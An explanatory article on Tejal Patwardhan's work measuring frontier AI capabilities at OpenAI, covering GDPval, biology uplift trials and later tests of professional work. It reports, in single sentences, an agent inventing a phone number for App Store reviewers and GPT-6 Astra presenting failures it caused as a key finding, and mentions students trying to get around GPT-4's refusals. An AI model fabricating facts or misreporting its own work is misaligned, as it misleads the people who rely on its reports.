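# Tejal Patwardhan's approach to measuring frontier AI capabilities at OpenAI

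## Who Tejal Patwardhan is and why she wants AI tested on real work

Tejal Patwardhan is a researcher at OpenAI, where she leads the team that tests what the most advanced ("frontier") AI models can do. She is the first author of GDPval, a 2025 test in which models do tasks from 44 occupations and professionals compare the results with an expert's work. She thinks developers should judge AI on the work people do for pay, with skilled people as the standard. Models now do very well on exam questions and competition problems, but those scores don't show whether a model can produce a usable spreadsheet or legal brief.

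### Career and team

Patwardhan started at OpenAI in 2023 on its Preparedness effort, which looks for severe risks from the company's models. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early product of that effort, describes a trial in which GPT-4 gave biology experts and students at most a mild "uplift", meaning an improvement over how well they did with their other resources alone. A vendor's commentary on the study, OwnYourAI.com's *Enterprise AI Analysis of "Building an early warning system"*, lists Patwardhan as the study's first author, ahead of Kevin Liu and Todor Markov.

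Her later work moved from biological risk to economic value, but in both cases the researchers measured the model against what people can do without it.

Between the two came a series of tests from the team she now leads. OpenAI calls it Frontier Evals & Environments in one recruitment text and credits it with GDPval and four other public tests:

- SWE-bench Verified, on fixing bugs in real software projects
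- MLE-bench, on machine-learning competitions
- PaperBench, on reproducing AI research papers
- SWE-Lancer, on freelance programming jobs

The same text lists the models the team tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. OpenAI's May job advert, *Technical Program Manager, Frontier Evals* (2026), calls the team simply Frontier Evals. OpenAI tells applicants that the team's purpose is to find out where frontier models succeed and fail, and what the results imply for developing and deploying them.

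Little of this is one person's work. Patwardhan and colleagues published the GDPval paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and nine of its nineteen authors share equal credit. Patwardhan has also spoken about evaluation to wider audiences. She appeared at OpenAI's DevDay conference in October 2025, in a session listed as "Evals in Action: From Frontier Research to Production Applications", and on the OpenAI Podcast in June 2026.

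### What an eval is, and how one wears out

An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's primer for business readers, *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), likens evals to product requirement documents because both turn vague goals into explicit ones. Whoever writes the test has to decide what a good result is. An answer key settles this for a mathematics problem. For work that has no answer key, such as a nursing care plan, the tester needs an expert baseline, meaning the performance of qualified people on the same task.

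Tests also lose their value over time. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* (2026), Olivia Watkins of OpenAI's Frontier Evals team and Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explained why the company had stopped using its own SWE-bench Verified. The test was saturated and heavily contaminated, meaning that material from it had ended up in the models' training data.

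The grading was also flawed. Expert engineers had reviewed the tasks several times when OpenAI assembled the set. But the two told Latent Space that when staff later examined a number of the tasks closely, they found faults in more than half of those. Most often the automated checks were too narrow. A model could fail for not using a function name that the check required but the task didn't give, which has little to do with whether it can program.

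Using problems from actual software projects did not protect SWE-bench Verified from saturation, contamination or bad grading. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) try to avoid saturation by scoring models on win rate, the share of blind comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work to the expert's. They argue that this measure has no upper limit, since testers can replace the human baseline with ever stronger models. That would keep the test useful for ranking models, but a score against another model no longer shows how AI compares with professionals, which was the reason for using experts.

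### Exams and ordinary work

When OpenAI released GDPval, Patwardhan told Axios that the company could finally measure its models "in the real world — not just on academic tests" (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*). She called this "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, a test on paid work measures progress toward AGI more directly than an exam does. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the announcement of GDPval, gives a more public-facing reason, to report openly on how models can help people.

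The paper criticizes academic-style tests for concentrating on difficult reasoning. In ordinary work, a professional also has to read through a client's files, work out which ones matter, and hand over a document that another person can use. Style and layout count along with correctness.

Patwardhan and colleagues recorded some failures that no multiple-choice exam could reveal. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares where characters should have been, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Other models failed to supply a promised file or did not use the data they were given. A manager would reject such work at once, even if the model had reasoned well.

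Exam scores probably do indicate which of two models is more capable, since OpenAI's successive models improved on academic tests while also improving at a fairly steady rate on GDPval. But exams are much worse at showing how far either model is from doing a job acceptably, which matters more to an employer or a government.

GDPval still resembles an exam in some ways. The GDPval paper acknowledges that each task is precisely specified and that the model gets one attempt, with the full context in the prompt, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Models performed worse when the team gave them less context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that self-contained projects leave out what happens between tasks, such as attending meetings or building a client's trust over years. OpenAI concedes in its own publicity that most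 jobs are more than a collection of tasks that someone could write down.

### A signal to steer by

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and the developer has to choose data and methods long before customers use the model. Evals let the developer measure what the model can do before then. OpenAI tells applicants that the team's work helps "steer our training, safety, and launch decisions". The "environments" in the team's longer name are task settings where a developer can both train and test a model.

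If test results guide training, the choice of test affects what models become good at. A laboratory that guides training with olympiad problems can expect better olympiad solvers, while one that uses office work will notice the black squares and fix them. This is the most practical argument for real tasks, and it does not depend on any economic forecast.

Using a test to guide training carries a risk, though. The test becomes a target, and scores can then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified was the industry's "North Star" for coding before OpenAI stopped using it. GDPval has some protection because OpenAI published only 220 of its 1,320 tasks. The rest are less likely to leak into other companies' training data, but outsiders cannot check the results on them.

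Expert grading is also slow. For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons per task for each model on the 220 published tasks. Each of these 1,980 comparisons took more than an hour on average, so a single model required around 2,000 hours of professional time. A laboratory can manage that for a finished model, but it is far too slow for daily decisions within a training run. For those, the developer has to use automated grading, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider their automated grader a full substitute for experts.

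### Measuring ahead of the economy

Economists usually study the impact of AI through adoption rates, usage patterns and growth in GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues call these lagging indicators. Electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. They argue that a capability test can show a model's economic relevance before most firms have adopted it.

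The electricity example also shows the limits of this argument. The paper cites a 1990 study by the economic historian Paul David, who described how American factories at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the work. An engineer in 1890 could have established that electric motors worked well, but that finding would have given almost no clue that the big productivity gains were three decades away.

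So an early measurement of capability can indicate which kinds of work could change if firms reorganise around the technology, but it does not measure economic effect. How soon firms will reorganise depends on factors outside the test, including regulation, liability and managers' willingness to redesign jobs.

AI may well spread faster than electric motors did, since a firm can buy access to a model without rebuilding anything. But in a November 2025 primer, OpenAI said that over one million businesses were using AI and admitted that some of them were struggling to get the results they expected. Most of the delay with electricity also came after the purchase.

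This objection is weaker against the paper's second argument for capability tests. GDP and employment respond to many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a change is due to AI. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told Axios that the direct effect on the job market would be hard to track. He expected the value to come from AI "as a complement to workers". A blind comparison on a fixed task avoids the attribution problem because the grader is looking at the model's own output. Evals and economic statistics measure different things, and the paper accepts that the statistics are informative once they arrive.

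### The gap between ability and measured ability

A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester did not bring it out. Elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and effort, has become more important as models have changed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evals treated models like chatbots, with the tester typing in a question as a user would and marking the reply. That procedure would miss much of what a model can do when it has software tools and hours to work.

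GDPval shows how much a model's results can depend on small changes. Without changing GPT-5's training, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told it to check its work rigorously and convert its files into images to inspect the layout. The model then inspected its deliverables this way in 97% of cases, up from 15%. Black squares disappeared from its files, the rate of egregious errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Telling o3 and GPT-5 to spend more effort on reasoning also raised their scores.

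Capability overhang is the gap between what models can already do and what people have measured or put to use. Some of the gap comes from tests that fail to show what models can do, and better elicitation can reduce that part. The rest comes from slow adoption. Both lead people to underestimate models. Someone who tried a model once with a short question has little basis for judging what it could do with a careful prompt and the right tools.

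This can be taken too far, since an enthusiast can blame any poor result on weak elicitation. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggests a remedy in the interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. Capability now depends on how much computing a model may use while it works on an answer, so Brown wants testers to plot performance against that amount or fix the amount in advance. Others can then test a claim about ability because they know how much computing it assumes.

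Some researchers have gone further than GDPval by testing models on complete projects outside the laboratory. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI agent that developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, including the forms, the privacy policy and the review process. The agent succeeded with one manual intervention, which the researchers judged avoidable. The project cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the reviewers. A coding test would have shown that the app worked, but not that the agent wasted money and made up a phone number.

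GDPval scores may therefore understate what a model could do with better prompts and tools, and overstate how useful it would be in an office where nobody has written the task out in full.

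## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people with biology

OpenAI ran its January 2024 biology trial out of concern that a chatbot might help someone create a biological weapon. Unlike GDPval, the trial compared how well people did tasks with a model against how well others did without one. OpenAI credits Patwardhan and twelve co-authors.

### How the 2024 trial worked

The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, each out of ten,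 without knowing who had used the model. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

OpenAI already knew that people could get dangerous information out of GPT-4. This alone is weak evidence of risk, because people may be able to find the same information with a quick web search. OpenAI measured uplift against the internet-only group, whose baseline was higher than it had expected because participants found a good deal of sensitive material online.

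On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy, and students 0.25 points higher. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, but OpenAI warned that this might only be because models write long answers, while people searching the web don't write down everything they find. Participants with the model were no faster, and innovation scores were low in every group.

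The experts gained more than the students, but the trial can't show that expertise was the reason, because the two groups used different models. Experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. Students had the standard version, and some spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals.

### What "not significant" meant

None of these gains was statistically significant. A significance test estimates the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when that probability, the p-value, is below 5%. A higher p-value doesn't prove that the model had no effect. People's scores vary for many other reasons, and with only 25 people in each group, that variation can hide a real gain.

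The number of tests also made a significant result harder to reach. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make fifty possible comparisons. At a 5% threshold, two or three of the fifty would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 gave no help. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For fifty tests, the p-value would have to be below 0.1%.

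Suppose, for illustration, that experts' average accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group. With 25 people per group, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/25), or about 0.42 points. The experts' gain of 0.88 is then about two standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of roughly 2%. That passes the usual 5% threshold but fails the 1% threshold that results from correcting for even five tests. The students' gain of 0.25 would miss both thresholds.

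OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the trial's difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy and made no correction for multiple comparisons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the correction. He argued that it makes sense when researchers make many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis, but that this trial had an obvious question from the start, whether people are more accurate with the model, which one test would answer. He thought OpenAI had probably made the mistake by accident, but that it had underreported a risk.

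Marcus is right about the main question. The correction is appropriate for finding out which of the five tasks GPT-4 helps with, but much too strict for deciding whether it helps at all. A sceptic could reply that it is easy to pick total accuracy as the main measure after seeing a good result. Marcus's proposal to use a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers register in advance deals with this objection.

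Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. OpenAI counted how many people scored at least eight out of ten, which it treated as a level of concern. On all five tasks, more experts reached that level with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same fifty experts did all five tasks, so if the random split put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, they could easily have come out ahead on every task. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level, against one of the 25 without it. If those five would have reached it with or without GPT-4, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

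OpenAI's researchers had themselves warned against relying on statistical significance. The standard methods are designed to prevent false alarms, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, missing a real danger may be far worse. They had kept the trial small partly for safety, since every participant learned something about biological threats, and they admitted that it could detect only very large effects.

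These warnings are hard to reconcile with the main finding that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". "At most" should describe the largest effect the data allow. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain runs from almost zero to about 1.7 points, so the true gain could be nearly twice the measured one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had the opposite concern, that even "mild uplift" might be an overstatement, because the researchers had tested access to information and not the ability to create a threat.

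OpenAI also said it was unclear how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous, so nobody knew how large a difference in points would matter. A better significance test would not have resolved this.

### From written answers to the laboratory

OpenAI next planned a laboratory trial with Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI (2024) noted in its announcement that a person can describe a laboratory technique in writing and still be unable to carry it out on real samples. Patwardhan, then a technical lead on the Preparedness team, stressed the benefits for science and the value of evaluating models "in a setting where scientists actually work" (Axios, *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, 2024).

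In December 2025, Los Alamos researchers published a small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues). Los Alamos National Laboratory says that OpenAI provided the models, but none of the paper's authors is from OpenAI. The researchers gave a harmless genetic-engineering task to ten employees with no laboratory experience. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If those four people would have finished in either group, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

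The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. They had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, as OpenAI had planned, but volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should drop formal significance tests and record in detail where people get stuck and how AI helps them.

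Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance, which avoided the kind of dispute that followed OpenAI's trial.

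Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). Two more finishers in the AI group would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that with so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling in the odds of success. Romero-Severson and colleagues had the opposite problem, because most people could eventually do their task without AI, which also leaves little room to see uplift. Testers have to get the difficulty about right before anyone has tried the task under trial conditions.

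The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the main result because it puts an upper limit on the likely benefit. The data are consistent with no benefit or a modest one, but a fivefold improvement for novices using these models is very unlikely.

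Written tests had suggested a larger effect. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator involved in the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices also gain more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI did substantially better on such tasks than those with only the internet, though the study had only 57 participants.

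One explanation is that hands-on skill is difficult to learn from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41% instead of 21%.

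The people who planned correctly may have been more able, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Still, according to the reanalysis, some of the failures were due to the models rather than the novices' manual skills, and models are improving faster than those skills.

OpenAI lists Patwardhan as one of nine authors on a different kind of laboratory study, *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025), conducted with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine, harmless laboratory procedure, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. The best combination made the procedure 79 times as efficient. Many of the other promising changes had smaller effects when the scientists retested them.

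This experiment tested the model's ideas, with trained people doing the bench work, so it did not measure uplift. No team of biologists had the same number of rounds to improve the procedure without GPT-5. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), Miles Wang of OpenAI called the result a novel improvement but not a foundational breakthrough. The result suggests that a model which gave novices little measurable help could be more useful to people with laboratory experience.

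### What a trial can show, and for how long

A randomised trial is good evidence about the people, tasks and models in it, but applying the result to others takes further argument. Active Site tested novices working alone, and experts may get more from the same model because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. METR wants trials with teams of experts but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure.

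Active Site's trial could understate or overstate what even novices can do with AI. Forty percent of its AI group never uploaded an image to the model, so more practised users might have done better. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into distinct tasks, which spared participants some of the hardest parts of a real project.

Estimating risk from uplift requires another judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The forecast is an attempt to answer the question OpenAI left open in 2024, though it is based on opinion.

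The models in a trial go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session. METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. A company typically has only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so Active Site's result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

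METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests predict real uplift, and relying on the quicker tests for releases in between. This only works if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is a problem for developers that publish a model's weights (the files needed to run it), because they cannot take them back.

The results for the internet-only group should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how far novices would get without AI. Forecasters expected 12% of them to complete the core tasks, and 6.6% did. Later researchers can use that figure to set the difficulty of their own tasks, but they will still need a new control group because the participants and the internet will have changed.

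## Blind comparisons between AI and professional work

Patwardhan worked on two other tests of professional work before GDPval. She co-wrote SWE-Lancer (2025) with Samuel Miserendino, Michele Wang and Johannes Heidecke. The test consists of more than 1,400 programming jobs from Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, with payouts totalling $1 million. A model that completed a job "earned" the payout, so each job was valued at its price on a real market. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), which describes a similar test, the leading models of the time could not solve most of the jobs.

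*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers by writing code from scratch, which is work that has no market price. Patwardhan is the last of *PaperBench*'s thirteen authors and one of eight who share equal credit. With help from an original author of each replicated paper, the team divided the replications into 8,316 small requirements that an attempt either meets or fails. They weighted each requirement by its importance to the paper, regardless of difficulty, and the score is the weighted share that an attempt meets.

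The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The human score is the best of three attempts, so it is higher than a typical researcher would get on a first try.

Both tests stay within computing. With GDPval, the team turned to occupations as different as nursing, law and property sales.

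### How the team chose and priced the work

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They had GPT-4o classify every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in their jobs. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important or frequent tasks weighted more heavily. People in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

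The team then recruited experts from those occupations. They had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. About one in ten applicants passed the screening. Each expert wrote requests based on their past work, usually with files attached, and supplied the finished product that a client or manager would expect. At least three people reviewed each task, with an average of five. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that a colleague could do the task with the material provided.

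The team priced each task by multiplying the hours an expert would need by the median hourly wage for the occupation. The experts estimated the hours themselves, and colleagues checked the estimates. The 220 public tasks average $398, though half are priced below $175. A GDPval price is an estimate of the labour cost, unlike a SWE-Lancer payout, which is the price of an actual job. The work may be worth much more or less than that estimate to the buyer.

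The headline score counts every public task equally, from the cheapest at $13 to the most expensive at $4,114. Weighting tasks by price, as SWE-Lancer did, would probably lower the score, because models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry. They think AI's impact is so uneven that a test should focus on the fields where the best models matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their rival test, GDPx, deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but a poor way to learn how well AI does ordinary office work, which is what Patwardhan's team wanted to know.

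### What the graders preferred

Graders came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranked the work by how well it met the request. The team removed model names from the files but did not change the style, which sometimes revealed the model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have used these clues to rank a model's work higher or lower.

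Graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better, the highest share of any model tested. The October 2025 preprint gives this figure but mistakenly describes it as "just over half" of tasks. The version for the 2026 conference corrects this to "just under half".

GPT-5 was better at following instructions, while Claude stood out for appearance, including document formatting and slide layout. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that little is known about whether graders judged as a paying customer would or went by superficial features. It is somewhat reassuring that when graders preferred the human's work, the most common reason they wrote down was that the model had not fully followed the instructions.

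Two human graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. Leaving ties aside, two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Chance agreement is higher when the model is weak. If both graders picked the human's work seven times out of eight without reading anything, they would agree 78% of the time. The team decided against the usual statistics that correct for chance, partly because the grades are ordered from loss to win, but versions of those statistics exist for ordered grades.

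A single comparison is weak evidence about a piece of work. An average over almost 2,000 comparisons is much more reliable because individual graders' quirks tend to cancel out, though any bias they share does not.

The automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But the grader uses GPT-5, and it agreed with humans less often when assessing OpenAI's more capable models. The team cites earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers.

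GPT-5's work was sometimes usable even when it lost to the expert's. The team asked other experts to review its losses, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the losses, they disagreed with the first grader and thought the model's work was better.

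### Trying the model first

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, not counting the time needed to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how long an expert would take to try the model, review its output and, if the result wasn't good enough, do the task without it.

In an invented case, an expert needs 7 hours for a task, a review takes 1 hour, and 40% of the model's outputs are acceptable. The expert reviews every output and, 60% of the time, must then do the whole task as well. The expected time is 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.2 hours, about a quarter less than 7. This assumes that the model's running time is negligible, that the expert catches every failure, and that a failed draft is no help in doing the task.

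In general, the expected time is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*, where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the expert's time and *w* the model's win rate. If *M* is negligible, the expert saves time only when *w* is larger than *R*/*H*. That threshold is 14% in the invented case. With the paper's averages of 404 minutes for the task and 109 for the review, it is 27%.

GPT-4o fell well short of that, and trying it first would have slowed the experts down. GPT-5 cleared it with a win rate of 39%. The expected time is then about 360 minutes instead of 404, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. The paper's estimates for four OpenAI models, as multiples of an unaided expert's speed, are:

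| Model | Win rate | No review | Try once, then do it yourself | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. This calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success. A model may fail repeatedly at the same tasks, in which case each new attempt only adds another review. However, the team says that people would improve their prompts and review faster with practice.

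The estimates are too pessimistic in one respect, because they count an output as a success only if it beats an expert's work, and most people would accept work that doesn't. The second group of experts rated about 71% of GPT-5's losses as at least acceptable. If those are counted along with its wins, roughly 82% of its work is usable, and trying it once would make the expert about twice as fast.

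The paper's calculation is too optimistic about reviewers. Graders who agree only 71% of the time are unlikely to catch every failure, and the calculation leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, a limitation stated in the paper. If the reviewer in the hypothetical case missed one failure in ten, 6% of all tasks would be delivered with a fault. The time saved would disappear if those faults took an average of about 37 hours each to fix, which is quite possible for a wrong diagnosis but unlikely for a badly formatted slide.

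The team calculated these savings from separate measurements and did not time anyone doing a task with a model's help. The savings are a prediction of uplift, which a controlled trial could test.

### How real the tasks are

Patwardhan and colleagues list realism first among GDPval's advantages over other tests. Experts rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 on average for how well they represented the occupation, though most of these experts came from the same pool of people who had written the tasks.

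The team's list of limitations weakens the claim considerably. The tasks leave out work that depends on personal data, a company's own software, knowledge that people pick up on the job, or communication with others, which is a large part of what a nurse or a lawyer does. GPT-5 did worse when the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing context such as where to find the data in the files.

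GDPval is also narrower than its abstract suggests. The abstract describes it as covering the majority of O*NET's work activities, and the public tasks do involve 26 of the 41, but these categories are very broad. The public set covers 208, or 14%, of the 1,470 more specific tasks that the paper counts in O*NET.

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with two other tests of economically valuable work. They found all three too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole jobs. They thought workers would instead hand over more of the execution to AI and spend more time planning and checking. They considered GDPval's realism "doubly limited" because the model also doesn't have to deal with the clutter of a normal office computer.

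By February 2026 the top score on GDPval was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The top score on the Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, was 4%. That test consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's.

Since the two tests use similar grading, the gap must come mostly from the work itself and the tools the models had for it. The freelance projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with 7 for GDPval, and most involve design, video or 3D models. Some of the usual software, such as Photoshop, would not run on the models' system. So the 4% shows how much a score on "real work" depends on which work the testers choose, not that GDPval's 74% is wrong.

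The third test, APEX-Agents, is closer to GDPval in subject matter, covering investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task takes a person only about two hours, but the top score was 30%. Models have to find the relevant information among irrelevant and duplicate files, which probably explains part of the difference from GDPval. The developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and an AI judge marks the answers against a list of required facts, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

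Another problem with GDPval, which will get worse over time, is that scores could rise without any improvement in the models. More than half of its tasks require web research, and about 5% are set at a time that is now in the past. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model tested later can look up what happened.

### Newer models and a stricter standard

GDPval has become less useful for comparing the newest models with people. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, does not include it in the results tables. OpenAI instead reported results on other tests of professional work, including 50.0% on internal design tasks and 40.9% on internal data-science tasks.

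The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) still runs GDPval tasks on new models. It found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. When Brand and Burnham examined the firm's version of the test, it used only the public tasks and had an AI judge compare models with each other, so it did not score them against human work.

Epoch AI has instead judged models' work by whether it would be acceptable from Epoch's own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October. The round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). For each task, Epoch listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

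Unlike a 65% win rate on GDPval, a score of 65% here means that the typical piece of work was about a third short of the standard. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Much of the surrounding work could have been sound, but an employer could not have used the conclusion.

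The next month Epoch tested newer models and got much the same result. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, which fits Patwardhan's view that high scores on academic tests don't show that a model can do the job.

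Epoch's result comes from one small research organisation, and its standard is strict, since managers also send back many human drafts. Hong, Burnham and Bye say Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and that its staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will make AI look further from doing the job than it is.

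## How test results enter OpenAI's release decisions, and what outside observers concluded

OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release using its Preparedness Framework, a policy on the most severe risks its models could create. GDPval has no formal role in that decision. The framework's second and latest version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was published that April. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

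### From a score to a decision

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under the framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without human involvement. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical.

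Staff test the model and write an internal report on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI publishes a summary in the model's "system card", a long safety document that accompanies the release.

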